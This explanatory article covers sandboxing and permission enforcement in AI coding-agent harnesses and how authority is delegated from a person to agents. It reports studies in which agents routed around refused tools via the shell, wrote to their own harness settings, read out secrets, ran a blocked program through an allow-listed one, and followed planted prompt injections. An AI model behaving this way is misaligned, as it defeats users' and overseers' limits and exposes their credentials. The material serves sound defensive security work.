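*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested where the harnesses Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI enforce their limits. Each run started in a fresh container without internet access. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued the harness's own tool calls, which shows what the harness blocks regardless of what a model would choose. In others, the same real model made the decisions for all three harnesses, with five runs per condition.

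In bypass mode, Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project directory, but its shell tool had no such check and could write there. When the real model was in control, it wrote the file outside the project in all five runs, and in four of them the file tool had refused first. These runs involved no attacker. The model got an error from one tool and used another, which is also how it recovers from harmless errors. Claude Code and Codex CLI did not restrict their file tools in bypass mode.

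Network access followed the same pattern. The web-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI check the address first, but in the scripted runs a shell command reached an internal host under all three harnesses.

Li and colleagues conclude that these checks belong to individual tools, not to the process. A harness check is a few lines of code that run when the model calls a particular tool. A kernel check applies to a process, and every tool that changes a file eventually needs some process to make a system call. In its default mode and the mode that accepts edits, Codex CLI already uses a kernel sandbox for writes, while Claude Code relies on an approval prompt.

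The experiments also showed that agents can often write to the settings files that hold their harness rules. All three agents could do so in bypass mode, and Gemini CLI's agent could also do so in the mode that accepts edits. The experiments did not show that the harness then adopted the changes. Permission bits can't protect these files from the agent, just as they can't protect Alice's SSH key.

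The model-based reviewers did better. Li and colleagues tested the reviewers in Claude Code and Codex CLI with five kinds of failing reply, such as an empty answer or a dropped connection. In all ten combinations, the harness retried for one to three minutes and then blocked the action. Codex CLI's reviewer approved all 30 harmless actions, and Claude Code's approved 14 of the 15 that reached it. Their weakness is that each reads the text of the action it judges, and Codex CLI's also reads the agent's own justification. Li and colleagues did not test whether hostile text could get an action approved.

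Li and colleagues compare these defences with three requirements that Anderson set in 1972 for a reference monitor, the component that checks every access. The program it controls must be unable to bypass the monitor or alter it, and the monitor must be simple enough to verify. Instructions in a model's prompt meet none of these requirements. A hook, a program that the harness runs before each tool call, meets the first two and partly meets the third. They credit a sandbox on the host with all three, but by "verifiable" they mean that the policy can be checked in advance, and nobody has verified the Linux kernel that enforces it.

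The experiments are part of a larger comparison, in which the researchers took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in current agents. They found equivalents for 11. Another 26 exist, but their protection depends on the model's cooperation or on a check that covers only one path. Another 14 work so differently that the usual reasoning about them no longer applies, and 65 are missing. None of the mechanisms for identity and privilege has an equivalent. Only four of the 11 equivalents are protections, and all four are at the boundary between the agent and the machine.

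The thirteen experiments cover 25 mechanisms. They confirmed the expected result for 16, made it more precise for seven, and moved two from "missing" to "present but weak". For 84 mechanisms, the verdict rests on the researchers' own analysis of documentation and design. The 65 are not a list of things for a kernel to add, because a mechanism missing from the harness may be present underneath it. For example, Linux can already cap the memory and number of processes for everything an agent starts, so a harness doesn't need its own memory manager.

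### How the kernel applies a limit to a command

On macOS and Linux, a process can reduce its own rights but not those of another process. A harness therefore starts a helper process, which restricts itself and then replaces itself with the command the agent asked for. The restrictions remain in force after the replacement, and every child process inherits them, so a test script that starts ten more programs gives none of them extra access.

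The macOS mechanism is called Seatbelt. To run `make test` for an agent, the harness writes a profile, a short list of rules that might allow reading everywhere, allow writing under the project directory and deny network connections. It then starts Apple's `sandbox-exec` program with the profile and the command. `sandbox-exec` passes the profile to the kernel, which attaches it to the process, and the process then becomes `make`. From then on, the kernel checks each operation against the profile as well as the permission bits. Apple deprecated `sandbox-exec` years ago, but harnesses still depend on it.

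Linux has no single equivalent, and harnesses combine several parts. Bubblewrap is a small program that changes which files and networks a command can see. It uses namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a process a private view of part of the system. For Alice's build, a strict version would go as follows:

1. The harness starts Bubblewrap with a list of directories to include.
2. Bubblewrap creates new namespaces for user IDs, for mounted directories and for the network.
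3. It assembles a directory tree with the system's programs as read-only, `/home/alice/app` as writable, and nothing at `/home/alice/.ssh`.
4. It sets a flag that prevents the process and its children from gaining privileges through a set-user-ID program.
5. It replaces itself with `make test`.

Inside this view the key does not exist, and trying to open it returns "No such file or directory". The new network namespace has no outside connection. If the agent needs some websites, the harness can leave open one channel to a proxy, a go-between program outside the sandbox that checks each destination. According to Anthropic, Claude Code works this way and asks the user when a command requests a new domain. Harnesses often include the whole disk in the view as read-only so that compilers and other tools keep working. The key then remains readable unless somebody excludes its directory.

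Landlock adds another access check without changing the directory tree. It is a Linux Security Module, but it uses no labels and needs no administrator. The helper creates a set of rules listing the kinds of access to control, adds an exception for each permitted directory, and has the kernel apply the rules to the helper itself. The key is still there, but trying to open it returns "Permission denied". A process can add more Landlock rules later but can never remove any.

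In *i was afraid of agents yolo mode for half a year*, the blogger rivik describes a homemade Landlock wrapper that lets the agent write only in its working directory and makes the rest of the disk read-only. Docker had slowed down work with USB devices and phone emulators. The wrapper is convenient because the agent can still read everything the user can, which for Alice would include the key.

Seccomp filters system calls by their number and simple arguments. It works well for blocking a whole category of operations, such as creating network sockets. It can't protect one particular file, because the `open` call passes the path as a memory address, which the filter cannot follow.

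On Windows, the harness can make a restricted copy of Alice's access token. It removes privileges from the copy, adds a list of restricting identifiers, and starts the command with that token, which child processes normally inherit. For each access, the kernel first checks Alice's ordinary identifiers and then the restricting ones, and both checks must succeed. This is the same kind of intersection as in AppContainer. A variant applies the second check only to writes, so the command can read what Alice can read but can write only where the access list names a restricting identifier, as in the project folder. The token doesn't control network access, so the harness needs a firewall rule or a separate account to restrict it.

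A container on Linux uses the same kernel features as Bubblewrap but brings its own set of files. When Alice runs a container with Docker, a background service unpacks an image that contains a small Linux system. The service creates the namespaces, sets resource limits, drops most Linux capabilities and applies a seccomp filter. It then adds the directories she named and starts the command. Her key is not in the container unless she shares it, but by default the container can connect to the internet.

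All of these mechanisms share the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel may let a command escape. A small virtual machine, or microVM, runs its own kernel. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes one for coding agents on macOS. Typing `sidekernel` starts a new virtual machine with a stripped-down Linux kernel and an Ubuntu file system, and the machine's first process mounts the user's current directory. The agent works in that directory as it would on the Mac. If it needs a file from elsewhere, the user must approve the transfer outside the sandbox. SideKernel keeps the credentials for Anthropic's service on the Mac, where a proxy adds them to the agent's requests, so after the first login they are never present in the virtual machine.

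Anthropic uses different mechanisms for different products. The claude.ai website runs code on Anthropic's servers in gVisor, which puts a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the code and the host. Claude Code uses Seatbelt or Bubblewrap on the user's machine. Forkast reports that Claude Cowork, the most isolated of the three, runs in a full virtual machine.

### Five harnesses compared

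The table shows how four widely used harnesses and Mini-SWE-Agent, a minimal one, are set up for ordinary local use. OpenHands is an open-source agent platform, and WSL2 is the Linux virtual machine that comes with Windows. Details change between releases.

| Harness | Default state | Mechanism by system | Network rule | Secrets | Child processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Model-based review on individual and team plans; user enables the sandbox | macOS: Seatbelt. Linux, WSL2: Bubblewrap. Windows itself: none | In the sandbox, approved domains only | User can list paths to deny | Covered if a sandboxed command starts them |
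| Codex CLI | Sandbox on, with writes limited to the workspace | macOS: Seatbelt. Linux: Bubblewrap or Landlock, plus seccomp. Windows: restricted token or separate account | Off until the user allows it | Most files stay readable | Covered |
| Gemini CLI | Approval prompts; user enables the sandbox | macOS: Seatbelt or a container. Elsewhere: mainly containers | Depends on the profile; open in the usual one | Depends on the profile or shared folders | Covered only in the sandbox |
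| OpenHands | Container, in the standard server set-up | Docker on all three systems | Open unless the user restricts Docker | Container gets what the user supplies | Covered |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | Limits on cost and steps | None | None | Commands get the user's environment | Not covered |

Two harnesses that both "have a sandbox" can therefore give Alice quite different protection. Codex CLI's sandbox is on by default. Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies to shell commands, while its other tools follow the permission rules. Alice also has two sets of rules to understand when one harness runs another. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenHands can use Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI as its engine.

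Protection is weakest in the secrets column. Limits on writing protect her files from damage, but a program can steal a key just by reading it. Programs also often receive API keys (passwords for online services) through environment variables, and Li and colleagues found that under all three harnesses they tested, a process could read another process's variables if both ran as the same user. When they asked a real model to read out such a secret, it did so in all five runs under Codex CLI and in all but one under Claude Code. Under Gemini CLI, it hid the secret every time. Li and colleagues attribute that difference to the model's behaviour, not to any protection in the harness.

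### Measured effects of the restrictions

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied how common such restrictions are and what they achieve. It defined ten mechanisms and checked 40 harnesses for each, making 400 combinations. It confirmed that the mechanism was present in 205 and absent in 83, but could not determine either for the other 112. For closed-source products, more than half of the combinations were undetermined.

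Of the 205 confirmed mechanisms, 109 are off until the user enables them. This count slightly overstates the problem because one of the ten kinds of mechanism is automatic approval, which weakens security and ought to be off by default. Without it, 83 of 175 are off by default, or nearly half.

To measure effects, the researchers wrote 23 programming tasks and planted an attack in each task's environment. In one task, the maintenance notes present deleting a job queue as a necessary step in a repair. The user's instructions stay legitimate, and the agent can finish the work without doing harm. One set of automatic checks measures how much of the task the agent completed, and another counts the attack's effects, such as a deleted file or a token that reached the attacker's server. The researchers ran the tasks in six harnesses, all with the same model, GLM-5.2. They switched each mechanism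 on and off where the harness allowed it and ran every combination ten times, for 2,500 trials in all.

| Setting | Attack effects, off → on | Task checks passed, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| Command allow list | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
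| Command deny list | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Limits on external tools | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Path restriction | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Project trust | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
| Prompt-injection filter (one harness) | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

Project trust controls whether the harness loads instructions and settings that come with a project. A prompt-injection filter looks for planted instructions in what the agent reads. Project trust reduced completed work only for Gemini CLI, which refused to start in a folder the researchers had marked as untrusted.

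Automatic approval has the largest effect. When it was off, a second language model rather than a human answered the permission requests, and attack effects still ranged from none in Qwen Code to 81.7% in Codex CLI. Harnesses probably differ in which actions they submit for approval.

The average for path restriction combines very different results from different harnesses. In Codex CLI, switching it on reduced the attack effects from 40 of 40 checks to none, and in a harness called gptme from 36 to none. In Claude Code the count was 39 of 40 either way, and Qwen Code barely changed. Gemini CLI's restriction is always on, yet 38 of 40 attack effects still occurred. Codex CLI's setting turns on its kernel sandbox, while Li and colleagues found that Gemini CLI checks paths in its file tool. Zhu and colleagues don't analyse the differences in these terms, but together the two studies suggest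 that a path restriction gives little protection if it covers only one tool.

Network isolation nearly eliminated the attack effects, but 162 fewer task checks passed, and 161 of these involved network access that the task required. In one task, the agent had to install a software package, and the installation also sent data to the attacker. With isolation on, Claude Code's agent could not fetch the package, so the installation failed and the data stayed on the machine. A rule that permits only the package registry would be better, if Alice knows in advance which registry her project needs.

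The allow list halved the attack effects. In one trial with the list on, Qwen Code blocked an unauthorised checking program, but the agent then ran it through a program on the list. The agent passed every check for the legitimate task, so a user who looked only at the finished work would have noticed nothing.

Alice should expect a deny list to work less well for her than it did here. This result comes from two tasks with six planted attack effects between them, whereas she would have to guess which commands to forbid. Completed work rose slightly because some of the blocked actions would have spoiled the agent's report by copying a signing key into it.

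All of these percentages come from one model, simulated services, and attacks the researchers designed. They show the direction of each setting's effect and which restrictions have gaps, but Alice can't use them to estimate how likely an attack is on her own machine.

### What keeps people from using a sandbox

Sandboxes are often inconvenient. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls them safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs configuring. Before building SideKernel, Prasakis surveyed 68 people who use coding agents. Of these, 26 (38.2%) ran their agents in an isolation environment, seven had stopped doing so, and 35 had never tried. Among the 35 who had never tried, 21 had never considered it and nine thought the security wasn't worth the effort. Six of the seven who had stopped also chose this last reason.

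Among the 33 people with sandbox experience, the most common complaints were having to set everything up again (eight), getting network ports to work (eight), and sharing files with the host (seven). Four said the sandbox was slow. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty.

A third of the respondents worked in security and Prasakis recruited partly through his own contacts, so he suspects that real adoption is lower than 38%. But the question may also have missed some users, since seven people who had "never" used a sandbox said that the one built into their coding agent was enough.

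He then wrote 23 tests for the three most common groups of complaints, such as whether a user can paste an image into the agent's session or whether installed packages survive a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes, a free but closed-source product, passed 19 each. Three other microVM sandboxes passed 12 each. SideKernel passed more of the nine file-sharing tests than Docker Sandboxes (eight against six), but fewer of the five networking tests (three against five). The comparison favours SideKernel somewhat, because its developer chose and ran the tests. The tests also check only whether a product has a feature, not how easy it is to use.

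Prasakis did not measure SideKernel's start-up time, memory use or effect on build speed. SideKernel gives up some security to feel like the user's own machine. It automatically shares the current directory, where the agent can read, change or destroy anything. A user who starts SideKernel in her home directory instead of her project therefore gives the agent her SSH key again. No one has formally reviewed the implementation.

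### "Agent security is just security"

The number of new sandboxes for agents has irritated some developers of older ones. Colin Walters, a Linux developer, thinks most of this work duplicates existing technology. In *Agent security is just security*, Walters (2026) writes that an agent that can run arbitrary code is "just another workload" as far as isolation is concerned. He was answering the developer of nono, a sandbox based on Landlock, who had written that nobody has built the tools to say "you can have this, but not that."

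Walters replies that such tools have existed for well over a decade. A container starts isolated from the host, and the user then grants access to what the program needs, such as a single credential file shared as read-only. He sees Landlock mainly as a way for an application to restrict itself further inside a container or virtual machine that already provides most of the isolation. He also uses separate Unix accounts for some things and says they work quite well.

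Walters makes one exception for credentials, where he accepts that agents probably need new tools. A typical program in a container needs a few fixed credentials and seldom leaks them unless an attacker takes it over completely, but an agent's needs change as it works, and a sentence planted in its input may be enough to make it give a credential away.

In a follow-up, *For agentic code execution, generic tools + skills and sandbox*, Walters calls the sandboxes built into Claude Code and Gemini CLI a bad idea and recommends sandboxing the entire agent. For actions that need more privilege, he proposes that the agent send a structured request to separate, trusted code, which checks the request and carries it out. Roy's broker for protected source files works on the same principle.

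*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) explores the opposite arrangement, in which the agent stays outside the sandbox and only the code it executes runs inside. This keeps the harness's credentials away from that code. But any tool that runs outside has to enforce its own restrictions, which brings back the gap that Li and colleagues found. If the whole agent is inside, the sandbox covers every tool but also contains the harness's credentials, unless a proxy like SideKernel's keeps them out.

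The evidence on containment largely supports Walters. Namespaces, Seatbelt and restricted tokens all predate AI agents, and in HarnessSecurity-Bench the kernel sandbox in Codex CLI stopped every write that the tests counted as an attack. His advice to share only what the agent needs is harder to follow when nobody knows in advance what it will need, and the survey suggests many people won't try. But these are problems of convenience, which better packaging can address without changing the kernel.

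He goes further, though, and concludes that there is no need to reinvent anything "from the kernel level up". Containment is only part of what Alice needs. In a container with only her project folder, the agent can't reach her key, but its edits still appear under UID 1000 if she has set up the container so that new files belong to her. With Docker's default settings on Linux, the agent may instead run as root (UID 0), and the files it creates then appear to come from root. Neither UID identifies the agent or connects its work with Alice's request.

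Li and colleagues reach a similar result from their map. Putting an agent in a sandbox does not give it a principal of its own, a trustworthy record, or an internal privilege boundary.

Walters could answer that each agent should have its own container or account, and that the container software can record which is which. This would work on a machine that somebody administers carefully. But a Linux container is a combination of namespaces and resource limits, and its name exists only in the software that started it. That software would have to record that container 17 was Alice's build agent, as well as who had asked for it to run and what Alice had allowed it to do. The kernel would enforce the container's limits without any of that information.

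## Delegating authority from a person to an agent and onward

In that case, the kernel has no record of a delegation, the grant by which Alice lets the agent act for her within stated limits. On an ordinary machine, she never makes such a grant. She starts a program, and it inherits most of her authority.

### What passes to an agent when Alice starts it

When Alice starts the harness from her shell, it gets more than her user ID. It also gets a good deal of authority that has nothing to do with file permissions:

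- The harness gets a copy of her environment variables, with any API keys and database passwords in them.
- It keeps any file that her shell had open, unless a programmer marked the file to close when a new program starts.
- One variable, `SSH_AUTH_SOCK`, gives the address of her SSH agent. This older kind of agent is a small program that keeps her unlocked keys in memory and signs login requests for processes that run under her account.
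- Command-line tools for cloud services usually store their tokens in her home directory. A child process doesn't strictly inherit these, but it has the user ID it needs to read them.

If a sandbox hides `/home/alice/.ssh` but leaves the SSH agent's socket reachable, Alice's coding agent can still use her key to log in to her servers, though it can't copy the key. She can set the SSH agent to ask her before each use of a key, and she can start the harness with an empty environment. But she has to think of every such route around the sandbox herself, and closing one may break something the coding agent needs to do, such as pushing code.

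Li and colleagues tested what happens when an agent starts a sub-agent. They covered three harnesses in three permission modes, with five runs of each combination. In all 45 runs, the sub-agent could write outside the project directory if and only if its parent could. Five runs per combination are too few to rule out exceptions, and the experiment used one model and checked one permission. Still, this is the result one would expect if the harness applies the same settings to parent and sub-agent.

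Inheritance is partly reassuring, since no sub-agent gains a right that its parent lacked. But the job usually gets smaller at each step while the authority stays the same. Alice's test sub-agent only has to run the tests, yet it can do everything the agent can do. Security engineers call the alternative attenuation, in which an agent may narrow the authority it passes on but never widen it.

Identity is also unreliable when a sub-agent reports back to its parent. The harness gives the sub-agent's report to the parent model with a label that names the sender. Li and colleagues had the sub-agent write a false label into its report. Claude Code rewrote the false label, and Gemini CLI wrapped the report so that the label couldn't pass as real. Codex CLI inserted the report unchanged, so the parent model couldn't distinguish the false label from a genuine one. The experiment did not measure whether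 the parent model acted on the false label.

### A language for acting on someone's behalf

Researchers at Digital Equipment Corporation studied this problem in the early 1990s, when a request to a file server might pass through several machines that the server trusted to different degrees. In *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (1992), Lampson, Abadi and colleagues wanted the server to treat a request as coming from "Abadi working through a remote machine" and not simply from Abadi. The mathematics is in a companion paper, *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, by Abadi, Burrows and colleagues. Their theory uses four terms.

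"Alice **says** s" means that the system may proceed as if Alice had made the statement s, which can be a request such as "write `build.toml`". A person's statements reach a computer only through a channel, such as a terminal line or an encrypted connection.

"A **speaks for** B", written A ⇒ B, means whatever A says, B also says. For example, Alice's login key speaks for Alice. Anyone may appoint a principal to speak for them, so if Alice says the agent speaks for her, the server accepts this.

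When an agent says that Alice says something, the statement is attributed to "the agent **quoting** Alice", written agent | Alice. This doesn't prove that Alice said it, because, as Lampson and colleagues note, the quoter could be mistaken or lying.

"The agent **for** Alice" is stronger than a quotation because the agent must quote Alice and Alice must also have delegated to the agent.

In these terms, every process under UID 1000 speaks for Alice. If the agent says "write `build.toml`", the kernel concludes that Alice says it, and the agent's name is lost. With "for", the conclusion is that the agent for Alice says it, which keeps both names.

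Setting up the delegation takes a statement from each side:

1. Alice says: (agent | Alice) ⇒ (agent for Alice)
2. agent | Alice says: (agent | Alice) ⇒ (agent for Alice)

In the first, Alice agrees that when the agent quotes her, it may count as acting for her. In the second, the agent accepts. An axiom of the theory holds that if Alice and the agent quoting Alice both say something, then the agent for Alice says it too. The agent for Alice has therefore said who may speak for it, and the server accepts this just as it accepts an appointment by Alice. From then on, the agent makes requests under the joint identity by quoting Alice.

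The second statement keeps the agent from using Alice's authority by accident. An agent that also works for Bob has to quote either Alice or Bob in each request, so the server can apply the right person's authority. Hardy's compiler had no way to choose which authority it was using for a request.

### Weaker than Alice, and different from the agent

An access list that names Alice doesn't grant access to the joint identity "agent for Alice", because that identity doesn't speak for her. Alice can read her SSH key, but the agent working for her can read only files whose access lists name the joint identity. An entry for "agent for Alice" also doesn't grant access to the agent when it works for Bob or on its own behalf. A single entry can thus specify both the agent and the person it works for, which a separate account could only suggest by its name.

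People would normally write these lists so that the joint identity is weaker than Alice, but the logic doesn't guarantee it. Abadi and colleagues describe a file server that might let a trusted machine, acting for a user, read a program that the user herself may only run, because the server expects the machine to run the program without showing it to her. The joint identity then has a right that the user lacks. They conclude that the meaning of delegation is a matter of policy or convention. If Alice's agent must never exceed her own rights, the system must also check her rights, as AppContainer does on Windows.

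The basic form of delegation isn't limited to particular requests, and Abadi and colleagues prefer to limit it with roles. If Alice adopts a role such as Repair, "Alice as Repair" is always weaker than Alice, who can do anything the role can do. She then delegates from that role, and the access list for `build.toml` gets an entry for "agent for (Alice as Repair)". This works well for a few stable jobs, but setting a new limit for each task would require someone to invent a role and add it to the list of every file involved.

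Delegations can also form chains. If the agent passes the work on to a test sub-agent, the sub-agent becomes "tester for (agent for Alice)". The parentheses matter because in "(tester for agent) for Alice", the tester need not have checked any evidence that the agent works for Alice, or even that Alice exists. The first form implies the second, but not vice versa. A record that only lists the three names would lose this difference.

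The theory doesn't solve the problem of the instruction planted in the software documentation. If the agent follows that instruction, the harness makes the request "Alice says: read the SSH key", which falsely quotes her. The server treats the quotation as genuine because Alice did delegate to the agent. She is protected only if the key's access list leaves out "agent for Alice", as it does by default in this theory.

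### Taos, an operating system with compound principals

*Authentication in the Taos Operating System* (Wobber, Abadi and colleagues, 1994) describes how the Digital group built the theory into Taos, an operating system for its own research workstations. Taos could run most Unix programs, but it replaced the user ID with objects called Auths. Each Auth represented a principal that the process holding it could speak for, and a process could hold several. A new component of the operating system, the authentication agent (unrelated to AI agents), stored the evidence supporting each Auth.

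Even an ordinary login was a delegation in Taos. When a user named Bob logged in to a machine called Vax4, his key signed a statement that the machine could act for him. His requests to file servers then came from "(Vax4 as OS) for Bob", because he could not make a request without involving the machine and its operating system.

Suppose that Alice's process wants to delegate to an agent's process on such a system:

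1. Her process obtains a reference to the agent's identity.
2. It calls `Delegate` with her Auth and that reference, and gets a new Auth that represents the offer.
3. It sends the offer to the agent's process.
4. The agent's process can check whom the offer comes from. It then calls `Claim` with its own Auth and the offer.
5. It receives an Auth for "agent for Alice", which it can use locally or over the network.

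In Taos, a child process inherited Auths from its parent, much as a Unix process inherits open files. Taos resembled today's harnesses in this respect. But a process could weaken an Auth by adopting a role before passing it on, and a parent could take an Auth back from its children. A program that held several Auths had to state which one it was using for each message.

The system could also include a program's identity in the principal. Before running a certified program, Taos checked a digest (a short fingerprint) of its contents and gave the program a role with its name. Lampson and colleagues show an access list that lets an accounting program read a file for one user on a trusted machine. An administrator could write Roy's rule for the compiler this way, though the compiler could still print the file for the agent.

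Taos needed only three changes outside the new component. The process manager had to handle inheritance of Auths, the program loader had to check digests, and every security-sensitive kernel call had to take an Auth as an argument. The third change would be the hardest to make in Linux, because existing programs call `open` without one.

Wobber and colleagues measured three operations, with these results:

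| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| First request to a server by a logged-in user | 143 ms |
| Delegation to a user logged in on another machine | 671 ms |
| First request that uses the delegation | 276 ms |

Most of the time went into cryptography and parsing the credentials. The workstations had four processors that each ran about 2.5 million instructions per second, and a single digital signature took 248 ms. Servers kept the result of a check for up to 30 minutes, so a file system client caused at most two checks in that period, no matter how many files it used. Delegation between two processes on the same machine needed one fewer signature. These delays would be negligible on current hardware, though an agent that starts hundreds of short-lived sub-agents would need signatures far more often than people did in 1994.

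Nearly 80 researchers and administrative staff used the system every day for a year, which is decent evidence that an operating system can support compound principals without hindering its users. It is weaker evidence about delegation to programs, because the most heavily used application, a distributed file system called Echo, used every security feature except general delegation. Users relied on logins and roles every day, but not on chains like "tester for (agent for Alice)".

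Many existing applications could handle only simple names, so Taos reduced compound principals to simple ones for them, turning "Workstation for Bob" into "Bob". Wobber and colleagues call these rules somewhat ad hoc and say that one could easily add a check that the intermediary is trustworthy. Any application that used the simple names would treat an agent for Alice as Alice herself.

### Handing over the object instead of the name

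An object capability lets its holder use a resource without the system checking who the holder is. Suppose Alice's agent wants the test sub-agent to read `build.toml` but not change it. On Linux or another Unix-like system, the agent's process can open the file for reading only and send the file descriptor to the sub-agent's process through a local socket. The kernel adds an entry for the open file to the receiving process's descriptor table. The sub-agent can then read the file through this descriptor but can't write through it.

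Passing a narrowed descriptor achieves little on its own, because the sub-agent still runs under UID 1000 and can ignore the descriptor and open the file by name with full access. A narrowed descriptor limits a process only if the process has lost its ambient authority.

In FreeBSD's Capsicum, a process that calls `cap_enter` can no longer open files by their ordinary paths or connect to network addresses by itself. It can still use the descriptors it already holds, and if one of them refers to a directory, it can open files inside that directory. The process cannot leave this mode, and its children start in it. `cap_rights_limit` reduces what a descriptor allows, for example from reading and writing to reading only, and the kernel rejects any request to add rights back. For the test sub-agent, the harness would open the project directory, limit the descriptor to reading, open a second directory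 for test output, and call `cap_enter` before starting the tests.

The seL4 microkernel, a very small kernel with a mathematical proof of correctness, uses capabilities to control all access. A process can't send a message to another without a capability for the channel between them. When a process copies a capability, it can keep all the rights or remove some, but not add any. It can pass a capability through a channel only if it holds the right to grant capabilities there. These rules enforce attenuation at every step, with no access list to update. Alice's agent can narrow the rights it gives the tester, and the tester can narrow them again for a helper, without asking an administrator.

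Capabilities such as file descriptors don't identify who delegated them. If Alice and Bob each give the same agent a read-only descriptor for a shared file, the kernel can't tell whose descriptor is whose when the agent uses them. Possession proves that somebody with the right to share the file did so, but not that the agent used Alice's descriptor for Alice's task. The seL4 kernel offers a partial remedy called a badge, which is a number that a server can attach to a capability for its channel before giving it to a client. Every message sent with that capability then carries the number, and the client can't change it. The server could record that badge 17 means "agent for Alice", but that meaning exists only in the server's records.

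Abadi and colleagues point out a further difficulty. If the holder of a capability may transfer it, containing it becomes a serious concern. If transfer is forbidden, Alice has to prepare a grant in advance for everyone her delegate might work with, which is awkward when the delegate is an agent that decides at run time to start five helpers. The service provider doesn't check in either case whether the holder is a reasonable delegate for Alice.

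An agent session needs both capabilities and compound principals, because capabilities are good for narrowing authority as it is passed on and compound principals for preserving the names of the parties involved.

### Delegation between network services

Network services have come closer to combining the two. OAuth is the standard behind the screens that ask whether an application may read your calendar. If Alice agrees, an authorisation server gives the application an access token, so the application never learns her password. The token limits the application to certain operations, called scopes.

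RFC 8693, an OAuth extension from 2020, covers services that receive a token and then have to call another service. It distinguishes impersonation, where the second service can identify only the user, from delegation, where it can also identify the party acting for the user. To delegate, an agent sends the authorisation server a token that represents the user, a token that represents itself, and a description of the access it requests. If the server's policy allows the request, the server returns a new token with an "act" claim, which names the current actor. Earlier actors can appear in act claims nested inside it.

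A shortened example for a payment might contain:

```json
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "invoice.pay",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "email-agent" }
  }
}
```

Here `sub` means the subject, Alice. The payment agent is making the request, and it received the work from the email agent. The similar expression in the calculus, "payment agent for (email agent for Alice)", can appear in full on an access list. Under RFC 8693, however, the receiving service must base its access decision only on the subject, the token's other top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed for information only. The bank in this example could refuse the payment because the payment agent requested it, but not because the email agent started it.

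The standard also leaves attenuation to policy. A sensible authorisation server will not issue a token with more access than the one it received, but this depends on how its operator configures it. An ordinary access token works for whoever holds it, including a thief, unless the system ties it to a cryptographic key. A later extension, RFC 9396, lets a token specify the amount, currency and recipient of an individual payment, which a simple scope such as `invoice.pay` can't do.

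The agent also needs a token that identifies the agent itself. SPIFFE, a set of open standards for identifying workloads (running pieces of software), gives each workload a name such as `spiffe://example.com/payment-agent` and a short-lived certificate or token to prove it. To get this proof, the workload connects to a local service that examines the process and determines its name, so no stored password is needed. SPIFFE identifies the software, but recording whom the software is working for requires an addition such as OAuth token exchange.

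Standards bodies have started to apply these parts to AI agents. In February 2026 the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of the US standards agency NIST, published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, with comments open until April. The paper proposed a project to demonstrate how existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE could serve agents. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has a working group called WIMSE on the identity of workloads that call one another across systems. Individual contributors have also submitted drafts about AI agents to the IETF, including one from March 2026 that mainly combines OAuth, SPIFFE and the WIMSE work. Anyone may submit such a draft, and it expires after six months unless renewed. As of spring 2026, neither body had finished a standard specifically for agent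 identity, and both focused much more on requests between services than on processes on one computer.

### Where the chain breaks on a local machine

The chain can break before the first request leaves Alice's computer. To get a token that names it, the email agent has to identify itself to the authorisation server and ask for one. But if the agent runs under UID 1000, it can usually read the token that Alice's own tools use, which carries her full authority. It can present that token instead, and the request then appears to come from Alice alone. This can happen without malice, because a model that gets an error with one credential may well try another that it finds on the disk.

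The local service behind SPIFFE has a related problem. In SPIRE, SPIFFE's reference implementation, this service queries the kernel on an ordinary Linux machine for a caller's process ID, user ID, groups, and the path or digest of its program. It can then distinguish a harness from a text editor if an operator has registered them by program. But it normally can't distinguish two sessions of the same harness that Alice starts under UID 1000, one to repair the build and one to handle invoices, so their network identities don't distinguish them either.

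The chain breaks again when a request arrives. Suppose a service on Alice's machine receives the token shown above, verifies every name in it, and then opens a file to complete the request. The token is data in the service's memory, and the `open` call has no parameter for it, so the kernel checks only the service's own user ID. The service can compare the token with its own rules first, but then it is a deputy with broad authority, and access control depends on its code making the right check every time.

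Taos avoided this break because the same Auth worked for a local kernel call and for a remote server. Wobber and colleagues list this as the one major advantage of building their design into the operating system. If they had put it in an application library, as many other systems did, local and remote principals would have remained distinct.

### An invoice, hop by hop

In one of Attahri's examples, an email agent finds an invoice in Alice's mail and asks a payment agent to pay it. Alice has set a limit of $200. The table works through this case with invented details. The genuine invoice is for $180. A forged one for $1,900 arrives the same day, and the email agent treats it as genuine.

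| Hop | Full inheritance | Service account | Attenuated delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice to email agent | Everything Alice has, including her bank token | Access to her mail and to the payment agent | May have invoices paid, up to $200 each, today |
| Email agent to payment agent | The same again | A message that quotes Alice | May pay this supplier $180, once |
| Payment agent to bank | Alice's own token | The payment service's token, valid for all its customers | A token limited to this payment that names Alice and both agents |
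| Forged $1,900 invoice | Paid | Paid, unless the payment agent checks Alice's limit | Refused |
| Payer in the bank's record | Alice | The payment service | Payment agent, for email agent, for Alice |

Under full inheritance, the $200 limit exists only as a sentence in the email agent's instructions. The payment agent is a child process with the same variables and bank token. If the email agent passes on the forged invoice, no check outside the two models would block the payment. The bank receives a valid request for $1,900 and records it as Alice's.

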